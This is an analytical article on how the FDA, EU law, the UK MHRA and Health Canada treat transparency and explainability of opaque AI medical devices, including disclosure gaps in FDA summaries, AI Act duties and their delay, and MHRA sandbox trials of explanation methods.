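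The FDA wrote the sample to show makers what to disclose. Its only detail about how the software reaches a result is that the software uses a convolutional neural network, a common type of deep learning model. The user sees one of three messages: Disease X is present and needs further evaluation, Disease X is unlikely, or the recording is unusable. None of the messages includes a reason for the result.

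The sample also shows how a detailed summary can mislead readers. The FDA compares the product with its predicate using a sensitivity of 87%, which comes from data used during development. The predicate's sensitivity is 82%, so the new product appears to lead by five percentage points. The independent test gave 84%, which reduces the lead to two points.

The subgroup results need similar care because some subgroups are small. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up 0.3% of the 25,000 test patients, or about 75 people. If a fifth of them have the disease, as in the full test group, the reported sensitivity of 83.6% is based on about 15 patients. The FDA leaves blanks in this table for confidence intervals, which show the range of values consistent with the data. With 15 patients, that range would be roughly 60% to 95%.

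Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA warns about software that rejects poor-quality inputs. It gives the example of two apps that detect skin disease with the same diagnostic model, but one discards more images as low quality. That app will seem more accurate if the discarded images were the difficult ones. The FDA therefore advises makers to examine how many cases their software rejects and what the results would be if it had got all of them wrong. The Disease X software also rejects some recordings, but the sample summary doesn't include the number.

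### Explanation as a possible hazard

In an appendix on usability, the FDA accepts that some models cannot be fully explained to their users. It says that a simple decision tree is generally easy to follow, but that a complete explanation of a complex deep network may not be feasible even if the user has comprehensive information on its "inputs, nodes, and weights". Users then cannot easily check whether a recommendation is right. The FDA suggests that makers test whether users can find, understand and apply the information they receive.

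An appendix on transparency covers heat maps and similar displays. The FDA says they can be valuable, but that without good design and validation for the intended users they "could also significantly mislead users". It recommends that makers test these displays and explain in the labelling what they mean. Although a clear explanation can spare a maker from review under Criterion 4, the maker of a reviewed device needs evidence that the explanation works, because it is another feature that could fail.

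The FDA also recognizes that if a device carries a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in some group of patients, telling users about it may not be enough to control the risk. For example, a warning that software misses cancers in dense breasts doesn't help a woman with dense breasts if her hospital has no alternative.

The draft is less careful about the benefits. It cites research showing that transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and that model cards can increase trust and understanding. Greater understanding is clearly good, but greater trust helps patients only if the device deserves it. An accurate model card also benefits a hospital that reads it and decides not to buy the device.

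### What the public summaries contain in practice

FDA decision summaries for AI devices often omit basic facts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of all AI devices cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. A large proportion lacked information on study design, efficacy, patient demographics or bias assessment. Only 6.1% of devices had any report of safety risks. For most devices, neither the summary nor a peer-reviewed publication gave the study's design or timing.

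These omissions limit what outsiders can conclude about testing. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* relied on the summaries of 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. It found prospective testing for 33 of them (5%) and testing that involved a human working with the device for 56 (8%). In prospective testing, researchers plan the study before collecting the data. If a maker ran either kind of study but left it out of the summary, the device would be counted as not having one, so the figures are better evidence of what makers report than of what they did.

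A larger count has the same problem. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues looked for public evidence on 1,357 devices cleared up to 5 December 2025. They could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, and three studies measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*. Their paper, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, says they found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summary pages and publications through automated searches. They would therefore have missed any trial that a summary didn't link to.

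HealthDay reports that 0.9% of devices in this study had peer-reviewed publications, whereas the study of benefit-risk reporting found published results for 39.4% of an earlier group. A gap that large must come largely from different counting methods. Abulibdeh's team was looking for outcome studies, which are much rarer than papers reporting a device's accuracy. By either count, a clinician who starts from the FDA's website will often find little evidence.

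*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 healthcare AI products, though not specifically their FDA summaries. The products received between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points, and the four without scientific publications scored lowest. All 14 had a specification of their inputs and outputs, but only seven had a summary of the method. Three described how people had labelled the training data. Only five disclosed where the data came from, so for most of the products a buyer could not judge whether it resembled their own patients.

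AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices* reported in January 2024 that, according to FDA scientists, few AI products on the market came with information consumers could understand about how the algorithms work.

### Trade secrets and information overload

One of makers' two main arguments for publishing less is that disclosure would give away trade secrets, a concern industry raised at the FDA's 2021 workshop. The FDA accepts this argument and, in the draft, tells makers to leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary.

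Keeping the technical description secret is reasonable, because a file that lets a competent reviewer produce an equivalent model would let a competitor do the same. The FDA lists model theft among the cybersecurity threats to these devices. But summaries often omit the ages of the test patients, the number of hospitals or the type of study. Secrecy is a poor reason for leaving these out, because a competitor cannot rebuild a model from them.

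The other argument is that too much information confuses people. The FDA agrees that additional information may sometimes "detract from understanding". It recommends giving users each fact when they need it, and suggests digital model cards with expandable sections. This is a good reason to keep a doctor's screen simple. It doesn't justify a short public summary, because researchers and hospital purchasing teams have time to read a long one.

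In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh's team says the absence of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", since the agency has sources that clinicians cannot read. The researchers call this lack of access "a separate, real problem". Their examples include MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports about device problems, which the public can in fact search, but they are right that clinicians cannot read the makers' applications. They want the FDA to require makers to register prospective trials in advance, so that outsiders would know a trial existed even if its results never appeared.

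Longer summaries might not solve the problem either. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give outsiders few ways to assess whether a device is fair. They say this hypothesis needs testing. The Disease X sample offers some support, since its table of results by race looks thorough but one row is based on about 15 patients.

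### Why the FDA's review leaves others uninformed

The FDA can question a maker in a way that nobody else can, such as by asking for more information before deciding if the test data look unrepresentative. That exchange often stays private. A doctor can learn from the authorisation that the device met the legal standard for its intended use, which for a 510(k) device is substantial equivalence, but not how strong the evidence was.

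Outside researchers who want to run the model on new patients, or check whether it relies on something irrelevant like the ruler in the melanoma photographs, need the software or the data. In its draft, the FDA doesn't ask makers to publish either. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that outside groups also can't reproduce many of the algorithms described in journals because the code and data aren't shared.

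Hospitals mostly want to know how well a device will work on their own patients and machines, and even the complete application may not include that information. The model card for Disease X includes a suggested test before full use, in which the hospital runs the software on some of its patients for a month and measures the results, or supplies past records for the same purpose. The test requires staff time and reliable diagnoses for comparison, and the FDA presents it only as an example, but it can reveal problems that the FDA had no data to detect.

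## What EU law demands

The FDA does not require the makers of devices it reviews to explain individual results. EU officials describe their law as stricter. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, and the EU's AI Board endorsed joint guidance in which they call explainability a binding obligation (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025).

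Two EU laws could require explainability in medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021, and a sister regulation, the IVDR, sets similar rules for laboratory tests. The AI Act covers many kinds of AI, but its main duties for medical devices do not start until August 2028. The word "explainability" does not appear in the MDR. The AI Act comes closer, but it mainly requires device makers to help hospitals interpret an output, which is easier than explaining how the model produced it.

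### Software, risk and instructions in the MDR

Annex I of the MDR lists the safety and performance requirements for all devices, and section 17 covers software. Manufacturers must design software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform in line with its intended use. They must develop it according to the state of the art, with risk management, information security, verification and validation. The section does not restrict the type of model. A neural network whose weights stay fixed after training should give the same score for the same mammogram every time, so its manufacturer can show repeatability without knowing what drives the score.

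The annex also requires makers to control risks in a set order, first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. This could indirectly lead a maker to provide explanations. If radiologists might rely too heavily on a score, the maker has to reduce that risk, and could try showing the reasons for the score or withholding it until the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram. Under the MDR, the maker chooses the method but must show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

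Section 23 requires a device's instructions to state its intended purpose, intended patients and users, expected clinical benefits, performance and remaining risks, in terms the intended user readily understands. Makers of diagnostic devices must also state the limits of accuracy. A doctor should therefore learn what a score means and how far to trust it, but the section does not require makers to explain why a particular patient received a given score.

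The technical file described in Annex II deals more directly with the model. The maker sets out the device's principles of operation and key functional elements, describes how the software was designed and developed, and summarises the test results. Notified bodies and authorities read this file, but clinicians normally don't. Like the technical description that the FDA required from Clairity, the file can be complete without showing what the network has learned to respond to.

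Makers also have to show that the device works for patients. Article 61 requires a clinical evaluation based on sufficient clinical data, and MDCG guidance from 2020 divides the evaluation into three parts for software. For example, the maker of a breast cancer risk model would show that its score is associated with later cancer, that the software calculates the score accurately and reliably, and that the score predicts cancer in the women it is meant for. The maker can do this with test data and patient outcomes, even if nobody knows which features of the mammogram matter.

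The public gets less information in the EU than in the United States. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, and most AI software is in a lower class. If a company also sells its AI product in the United States, a European doctor may learn more about it from the FDA's website than from EU sources.

### What notified bodies ask instead

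Notified bodies have to turn these general requirements into questions for manufacturers. The German notified bodies' association drew up a questionnaire on AI in medical devices, and Team-NB, the European association, adopted a version in November 2024. The questions cover the product's intended purpose, the developers' qualifications, the data, the training and testing of the model, and monitoring after sale. Interpretability is included as part of evaluating the model, but not every model has to be interpretable. The notified bodies do not consider software that keeps learning while in use certifiable unless the manufacturer can keep it within the limits it has validated.

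The questionnaire isn't law, but manufacturers need the certificate, so they have about as much reason to answer as American applicants have to answer an FDA reviewer.

A notified body does not have to read every technical file before it issues a certificate. For class IIb devices, it must assess at least one representative device from each generic group, and for class IIa, at least one from each category. MDCG (2025) confirms that the same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI. A company with several similar imaging products could therefore get a certificate that covers a model whose file the notified body hasn't yet examined.

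### Whom the AI Act protects

The AI Act treats a medical device as a high-risk AI system if a notified body has to assess it. According to MDCG, this means all AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III and a few in class I, such as those with a measuring function. The high-risk category excludes class I software that the maker certifies itself and tools that a hospital builds for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption.

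The duties in Articles 13 and 14 fall on the provider, which for a device is the maker. Article 13 benefits the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the AI under its own authority, which is usually the hospital. The MDR instead uses the term "user", which covers any health professional or lay person who operates the device, and MDCG warns that the two terms are not interchangeable. If a nurse operates a hospital's device, she is the user and the hospital is the deployer.

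Article 13 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of patients. They must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a maker whose model offers no explanations can argue that it has nothing to describe. The three regulators' 2024 principles are similarly qualified, calling for a model's logic only "when available".

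Article 14 requires the maker to design the device so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, decide not to follow that output, and stop the device. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but it doesn't require the maker to build one.

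A stop button is not always safe. MDCG says that the maker of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow human intervention at critical points in an operation if intervening would leave the patient at risk. Makers have to decide how to handle such cases in their risk assessment.

Article 86 gives people affected by some AI-based decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, but medical devices normally become high-risk through Annex I, which lists product safety laws. So if a doctor relied on a risk score to refuse a woman extra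 screening, she would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation from the hospital.

Some systems that triage emergency patients may be exceptions, because they are medical devices that also fall under Annex III. MDCG says that Annex I alone should prevail if a device falls under both annexes, but it says so in an answer about which assessment procedure to follow. A court might still decide that patients keep the right to an explanation.

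EU data protection law separately entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. A doctor who weighs a score against other evidence makes the decision herself, so patients will often not have this right. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others draw strongly on it. That reasoning could also apply to a hospital that followed a risk score almost mechanically.

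| Provision | Who has the duty | Who benefits directly | What they should get | Does it cover a typical AI device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDR, Annex I, section 23 | Maker | User | Purpose, performance and risks, in understandable terms | Yes, already |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Maker | Deployer | A system whose output it can interpret, with instructions | From August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Maker | People who oversee the device | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | From August 2028 |
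| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | An account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Generally not |

Makers of devices that interact directly with patients, such as symptom-checking chatbots, must also ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule applies whatever the device's risk class, but it does not require makers to tell patients how the system works.

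### Does the law support the guidance?

The joint guidance goes further than these articles. MDCG writes that transparency and explainability are "not only expectations but binding obligations" for high-risk medical AI. It says that makers must ensure deployers can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of a device's AI, and that deployers should be able to understand how the system "reaches its outputs".

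The articles clearly support the part about limitations, because Article 13 requires makers to disclose them and Article 14 requires that overseers can understand them. They also support most of what a deployer would need to know about behaviour, such as accuracy and the circumstances in which the system creates risks. They give weaker support to the part about logic. The Act requires makers to describe the system's general logic in the technical documentation, which they prepare for authorities and notified bodies, but Article 13 doesn't include that description in the information deployers must receive.

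The best support for the group's reading comes from the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. According to one, makers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work. Another describes transparency as allowing "appropriate traceability and explainability". Courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, and "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13 is unclear. But a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, and these articles require transparency so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly.

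How much explanation that purpose requires depends on the device. A doctor can interpret a risk score from Allix5 without knowing which features of the mammogram raised it. But if software only tells her to stop a patient's medication, she may be unable to use that advice appropriately without knowing which laboratory result prompted it. On this reading, Article 13 could require reasons for the output of some devices but not others, which is a narrower requirement than the one claimed in the guidance.

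MDCG also overstates what the law requires for patients. It says that the rules on transparency and human oversight reinforce the need to inform "deployers and affected persons" about a system's capabilities and risks. Articles 13 and 14 require that deployers and overseers receive this information. A hospital may pass it on, and national law on medical consent may require a doctor to do so, but neither article entitles the patient to it.

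According to its own disclaimer, the guidance is not a Commission document, does not represent the Commission's official position, and is not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law. The guidance will have its influence through the notified bodies, which are among its intended readers. If they adopt its language, they could ask makers of opaque models to explain the models' logic, and the makers would find it hard to refuse, whatever a court later decides about Article 13.

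The obligation is not yet in force. The guidance appeared more than two years before the AI Act's duties for devices were due to begin, and the EU has since postponed those duties.

### The omnibus delays the duties

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk duties for devices would have started on 2 August 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*. Lawmakers changed this in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act.

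The European Parliament first wanted a bigger change. Its amendments of 26 March 2026 would have set a new start date of 2 August 2028 and moved medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product's own safety law. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, but EU institutions are supposed to take its requirements into account when they write rules under the product law.

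Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May that kept the delay but left devices in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reported that industrial AI was exempted after sustained pressure from Germany, but medical devices were not. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* called the question of whether AI devices fall under the high-risk rules "settled". In June the Parliament gave final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

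Devices already on sale when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless the maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches an opaque model in early 2028 may therefore never have to make that version comply with Article 13.

The omnibus also allows the duties to be reduced later. The new Article 2(13), reproduced in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows limits on specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law in Section A already gives equivalent or better protection. A limit must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary acts. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the aims are to make compliance easier and reduce duplication.

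Articles 13 and 14 both fall within that range, so the Commission will have to decide how much of them the MDR already covers. It could reasonably treat the rules on stating a device's purpose, accuracy and risks as equivalent, because section 23 of the MDR's Annex I requires much the same information. It would be harder to find an MDR counterpart to Article 14's provisions on automation bias and on overriding the system. A claim of equivalence is also harder to make because the MDCG has already conceded that the MDR and IVDR "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems".

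### The proposal to take devices out

Even before the omnibus deal, the Commission had proposed a more radical solution. On 16 December 2025 it published a proposed revision of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023, which includes an article that would move both laws from Section A to Section B. This change takes up a single line in the proposal's summary (European Commission, 2025). Devices would keep the high-risk label, but Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly. The new mechanism for trimming individual duties would not cover devices either, because it is limited to Section A.

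Other parts of the proposal would also affect the scrutiny of AI devices. The European Commission wants to put some software into lower risk classes. Software that dropped into class I and no longer needed a notified body would fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, even if devices stayed in Section A. In classes IIa and IIb, a notified body would assess the technical file of one representative device, which in some cases could represent the maker's entire portfolio. Notified bodies would no longer have to check such files systematically during later surveillance of the maker.

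The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It argued that the measures were targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives, and pointed to its recent evaluation of the two laws. It estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year, but this figure doesn't show how much of the saving would come from the AI change, or any harm it might do to patients. Of the 427 valid responses to the Commission's call for evidence, 260 came from companies and business associations and one from a consumer organisation.

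Member states have been broadly sympathetic. The Council of the European Union's progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), recorded that several delegations supported a single framework for AI devices. Some of them wanted to add to the proposed powers for setting AI requirements under device law. The Council had not yet agreed its position.

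### Duplicate duties or lost safeguards

MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, wants companies to meet AI requirements through the MDR and IVDR alone. Its case is reasonable, because a maker of diagnostic software already needs a risk management system, a technical file, clinical evidence and a certificate from a notified body, and the AI Act requires its own version of several of these. Notified bodies are also scarce. The European Commission counted 51 under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR, and it blames unpredictable certification for delays and for the loss of some devices from the market. Hogan Lovells expects dual compliance to make regulation more complex and slow access to the market.

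Current law already removes part of the duplication, though. Makers can prepare one technical file for both laws and add the AI Act's elements to their existing quality system, and MDCG strongly encourages them to combine the paperwork. The device also goes through only the MDR's assessment procedure. The AI Act still adds requirements, including rules on logging, data governance and human oversight, and some of these are a burden because they are new rather than because they repeat existing rules.

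MedTech Europe defended the Parliament's March position in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, arguing that transparency, human oversight and the other safeguards would "remain intact", with specialised notified bodies checking them under the MDR. That would be a good outcome, but it depends on somebody writing the safeguards into device law. The Commission's summary of its proposal lists cybersecurity as an addition to the requirements in Annex I of the MDR, but not AI transparency or human oversight, so these would depend on later rules.

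Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, made this objection to the Parliament's March amendments. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that AI devices would have kept the high-risk label without "meaningful high-risk obligations". It also rejected mirroring the AI Act's requirements in the MDR and IVDR, saying this would not close the gap. Negotiators dropped that version of the change in May, but the Commission's proposal would have the same legal effect, so the criticism still applies.

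The testing organisations agree with much of this. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, warned on 3 December 2026 that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies that earn fees from these checks, and MedTech Europe's members pay those fees.

For explainability, patients would lose less than the dispute suggests. The MDR's requirements for clinical evidence and for information about performance and risks would remain, and Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act never required makers to explain every output. But those articles are the only EU rules that explicitly require device makers to make an AI's output interpretable and to counter automation bias. Without replacement rules, a notified body that wanted to require either would have to rely on the MDR's general provisions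 on risk and use error.

### The December vote

The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the MDR revision on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely retained the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband complained about AI Act exemptions the same day, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form.

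The full Parliament still has to vote on its position, and in June it was aiming to do so in early 2027. The member states must also agree on a position in the Council. The two institutions must then negotiate and formally adopt a common text, and either could reopen the question of AI, as negotiators did with the omnibus in May. If they finish before 2 August 2028 and devices move to Section B, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to medical devices. Otherwise, makers will have to comply from that date with whatever parts of the two articles the Commission has left in place.

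## How the UK, Canada and Asian regulators treat opaque models

Britain left the EU before the Medical Device Regulation took effect. Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows current EU law. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) says the 2002 regulations don't address explainability, transparency or interpretability. It also says that many devices now in use, including some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable and are acceptable under the existing framework.

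An opaque model can therefore legally be used on British patients, as it can in the United States. In 2022 the MHRA committed to studying what this means for safety, and it has since worked with companies testing several kinds of explanation.

### Project Glass Box

The MHRA's *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme roadmap*, first published in October 2022, included a work package on AI interpretability called Project Glass Box. The project started from the MHRA's view that device requirements did not adequately account for "human interpretability" or its consequences for safety and effectiveness.

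The MHRA planned to explain how a model's opacity becomes a safety problem and how interpretability affects usability. It also planned guidance to ensure that models are "sufficiently transparent to be reproducible and testable". A maker could probably make a model reproducible and testable with good documentation, without being able to explain any individual output.

The MHRA planned as its main product best-practice guidance on "human-centred" AI devices. The guidance would have stressed the performance of "the human-AI team" over that of the model alone, and described how uninterpretable AI might affect that performance. Asking how a model affects the team's performance is more useful than asking whether the model is explainable. Opacity matters less if radiologists make better decisions with the model than without it, and a high accuracy score does little to justify using a model that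 makes their decisions worse. The MHRA also promised to support outside work on standards for trustworthy AI.

The MHRA did not include the Project Glass Box guidance among the documents it hoped to draft by the end of 2022. In February 2025 the agency updated its list of publications, *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device*. The AI section listed research on adaptive algorithms and three sets of joint principles with the FDA and Health Canada, but not the Glass Box guidance. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* describes the project as "in process".

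By October 2025 the MHRA was reporting that guidance still did not specify explainability in enough detail, three years after it began a project to fix this. The agency said it was developing guidance on AI devices. This guidance is meant to draw on the AI Airlock and may include some of the project's content.

### OncoFlow and the price of a simple model

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out real products with the regulator's help before the rules are settled. The MHRA received 40 applications for the pilot, which ended in March 2025, and four companies completed it. Two of them tested explanations with clinicians.

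The first, OncoFlow, makes software for meetings where cancer specialists decide on treatment together. One component extracts facts about the patient from written medical reports, and another matches the patient to treatment guidelines. OncoFlow expected simple rule-based software to be easier to explain, but thought large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, might perform better.

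OncoFlow tested this on 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at Barts Health, an NHS trust in London. The rule-based software could find dates and numbers but performed poorly overall, because it could not connect a tumour's characteristics with findings in differently worded reports. The best LLM version extracted the clinical data with up to 90% accuracy. For the matching task, the company combined an LLM with a search of the guidelines, so each recommendation came with the passages it was based on. The best version found the relevant general guidelines with 92% accuracy.

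OncoFlow then added explanations to the more accurate but opaque models. It used SHAP, which calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and LIME, which estimates an input's influence by changing it slightly and measuring the effect. For data extraction, SHAP ranked distant spread of the cancer and HER2 status, a tumour marker that guides treatment, as the most influential features. OncoFlow also had the model write out its reasoning, which the MHRA said made sources of error easier to trace.

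However, the company's standard for a good explanation was weak. It hypothesised that explainability could be verified by checking for "clear, comprehensible, and consistent justifications", but a justification can be all of these and still misdescribe the calculation that produced the output. Quoting a guideline is safer in this respect because a doctor can read the passage and judge whether it supports the recommendation, whatever happened inside the model.

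OncoFlow also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as "extremely important", and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any explanation. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six wanted step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. Nobody wanted the software to leave out information about uncertainty.

These answers come from a small group and show what clinicians want, but not whether explanations would help them notice a wrong recommendation. The clinicians also expected more detail in acute and high-risk cases. In its guidance on decision support, the FDA assumes that professionals facing an urgent decision have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Both may be right, in which case clinicians want more explanation in urgent cases even though they have no time to read it.

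### SmartGuideline and the trainee doctors

The other product was AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which answers medical questions by searching the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatment. AutoMedica put 436 questions to it and to ChatGPT-4o. SmartGuideline gave no answers with invented facts or sources, while ChatGPT gave 23. SmartGuideline failed to answer five questions and ChatGPT three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the failures depended on wording. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

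Nineteen trainee GPs then assessed a sample of SmartGuideline's answers. Of the trainees, 83% found the answers moderately or strongly explainable, and 72% thought the information was unbiased. In discussion, they were more concerned about bias in the guidelines, which they felt did not always represent diverse populations, than about bias in the software.

All the trainees also felt that medical consensus supported the answers at least moderately, so the exercise gives little idea of how they would have reacted to a persuasive wrong answer. The MHRA acknowledged that the test had not established how much explanation clinicians need before they trust a tool. It suspected the amount varies with their knowledge, familiarity with the patient and comfort with digital tools, and it favoured layered explanations that users can expand.

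### Doubts at the MHRA's workshop

On 18 March 2025 the MHRA held a workshop on explainability with clinicians, academics, companies and other public bodies. The resulting report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, is more sceptical than the case studies, though it is not formal policy.

The report lists three problems that earlier MHRA work had identified. Explanation methods often fail to show how the model works and instead add another layer for the user to interpret. Many AI-generated explanations are too vague or give too little detail to help. The third problem is the belief that making a model interpretable must make it less accurate. The report calls this a myth, since simpler models may be just as effective and safer.

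OncoFlow's results don't fit the last point well, because its simple software failed. But the company compared LLMs with hand-written rules for reading free text, which is hard for simple software. A transparent model might do much better with a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The trade-off between transparency and performance probably depends on the task, and regulators could reasonably expect a maker who chooses an opaque model to show that a simpler one performed worse.

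Participants pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models of their own, which also need explaining, and that the factors these methods pick out may not match a clinician's reasoning. They suggested comparing several methods to see where the results agree. They also worried that clinicians may doubt their own judgement when they override software, and that a little knowledge of AI can make users overconfident.

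Participants were more supportive of explainability statements, which describe in plain language how a product works. OncoFlow wrote one with the MHRA. Participants wanted a standard template, and complained that existing statements include too little about how users will interpret the information. These statements describe the product as a whole, so a doctor could not use one to find out why the software recommended a drug for a particular patient.

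The workshop report also describes BS/AAMI 34971, a technical standard on managing the risks of machine learning in devices. The standard defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way that humans can understand, if possible with the weight of each factor. It is the clearest British text on what to do about an opaque model. The standard allows the maker to use one, but if its opacity makes full explanation impossible, the maker should justify this and reduce the risks in other ways.

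### What the MHRA concluded

After the pilot, the MHRA recommended that future guidance tell developers to fit explanations to the clinical question, the risk and the time available to the user. Regulators may need an explanation of how the model behaves overall, while clinicians and patients may need reasons for an individual result. Where appropriate, software should also show what it did not consider. For instance, OncoFlow may leave a patient's preferences out of a recommendation because they don't appear in the medical record.

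None of this binds makers. The MHRA says that the pilot report does not constitute formal guidance.

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) presents the results. Panakeia developed a different type of explanation for PANProfiler Colorectal, its software for analysing images of tissue samples. The software gives measurements of the tissue and tumour in the sample alongside each result. The MHRA considered this more structured and verifiable than "a purely visual heatmap".

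A pathologist can check a measurement of how much of a sample is tumour more easily than a patch of colour. But the measurement could be correct even if the model relied on something else. The companies, not the MHRA, also carried out and analysed all the virtual and real-world tests in this phase, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*.

The developers of Octopath, another pathology product, told a workshop that it detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. The MHRA treated these findings as illustrative. If they are correct, a pathologist reviewing the cells the software marked may wrongly reject some of them, and explanations may not solve that problem. A laboratory stain would be a better check than the pathologist's opinion.

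Workshop participants in the second phase also said that clinicians may check outputs less carefully once a product has proved reliable, and so miss the few errors that remain. The MHRA concluded that manufacturers may be wrong to treat human oversight as a "fixed" safety control. An on-screen explanation has the same weakness, because it protects the patient only if the clinician still reads it.

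Only one of the phase 2 report's 31 recommendations mentions explainability. It tells manufacturers to design explanations in close collaboration with clinical users. The recommendations to the MHRA call for guidance on subjects including human oversight, performance metrics and changes to devices. The agency still describes explainability as important but seems to have other priorities.

### The national commission and the new regulations

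In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. According to an account of the commission's evidence on Patient Safety Learning's website, transparency and explainability "will be key" to the continued use of AI. Patients, the public and professionals all said explanations of an AI system's outputs need to be clear.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, they include better transparency for device users, more regular performance reports, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. They also include staged authorisation, in which selected hospitals use a product while its maker gathers further evidence. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists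 highlighted continuous monitoring and public access to safety information. Neither summary mentions a duty to explain individual outputs. The government has said it will respond separately.

The commission also found that many makers classify their own AI products as Class I, the lowest risk class, and put them on the market by registering them. If the MHRA relied on approved bodies (the British counterpart of notified bodies) to check explanations, those products would not be checked.

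The government is also revising the 2002 regulations. In *UK medical devices reform*, Hogan Lovells expected the government to adopt the draft regulations in late 2026. The draft would base the essential requirements for devices partly on the EU's MDR and IVDR. Since the MDR doesn't mention explainability, copying its requirements would not in itself oblige makers to explain a model.

Another part of the draft, which could matter more for opaque models, would let devices authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia enter the British market by relying on the foreign decision. A product like Allix5, which the FDA authorised without requiring a reason for any woman's score, might qualify. Britain would then in effect accept the FDA's view of how much explanation is enough, unless the MHRA added its own conditions.

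### Canada's 2025 guidance

Health Canada released its guidance on machine learning devices on 5 February 2025. The guidance sets out the information manufacturers should provide to show that a device is safe and effective before it is sold (Fasken, *Pre-Market Considerations for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The agency had issued a draft in August 2023 (BLG, *Health Canada’s evolving regulatory framework for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, 2025).

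Mondaq's *New AI technologies push Health Canada to modernize its medical device pre-market* describes transparency in the draft as telling caregivers about security hazards and the device's effectiveness so they can make informed decisions for their patients. A manufacturer can do this without knowing how its model reaches an output. The 2024 joint principles, which Health Canada also signed, are no stricter on this point.

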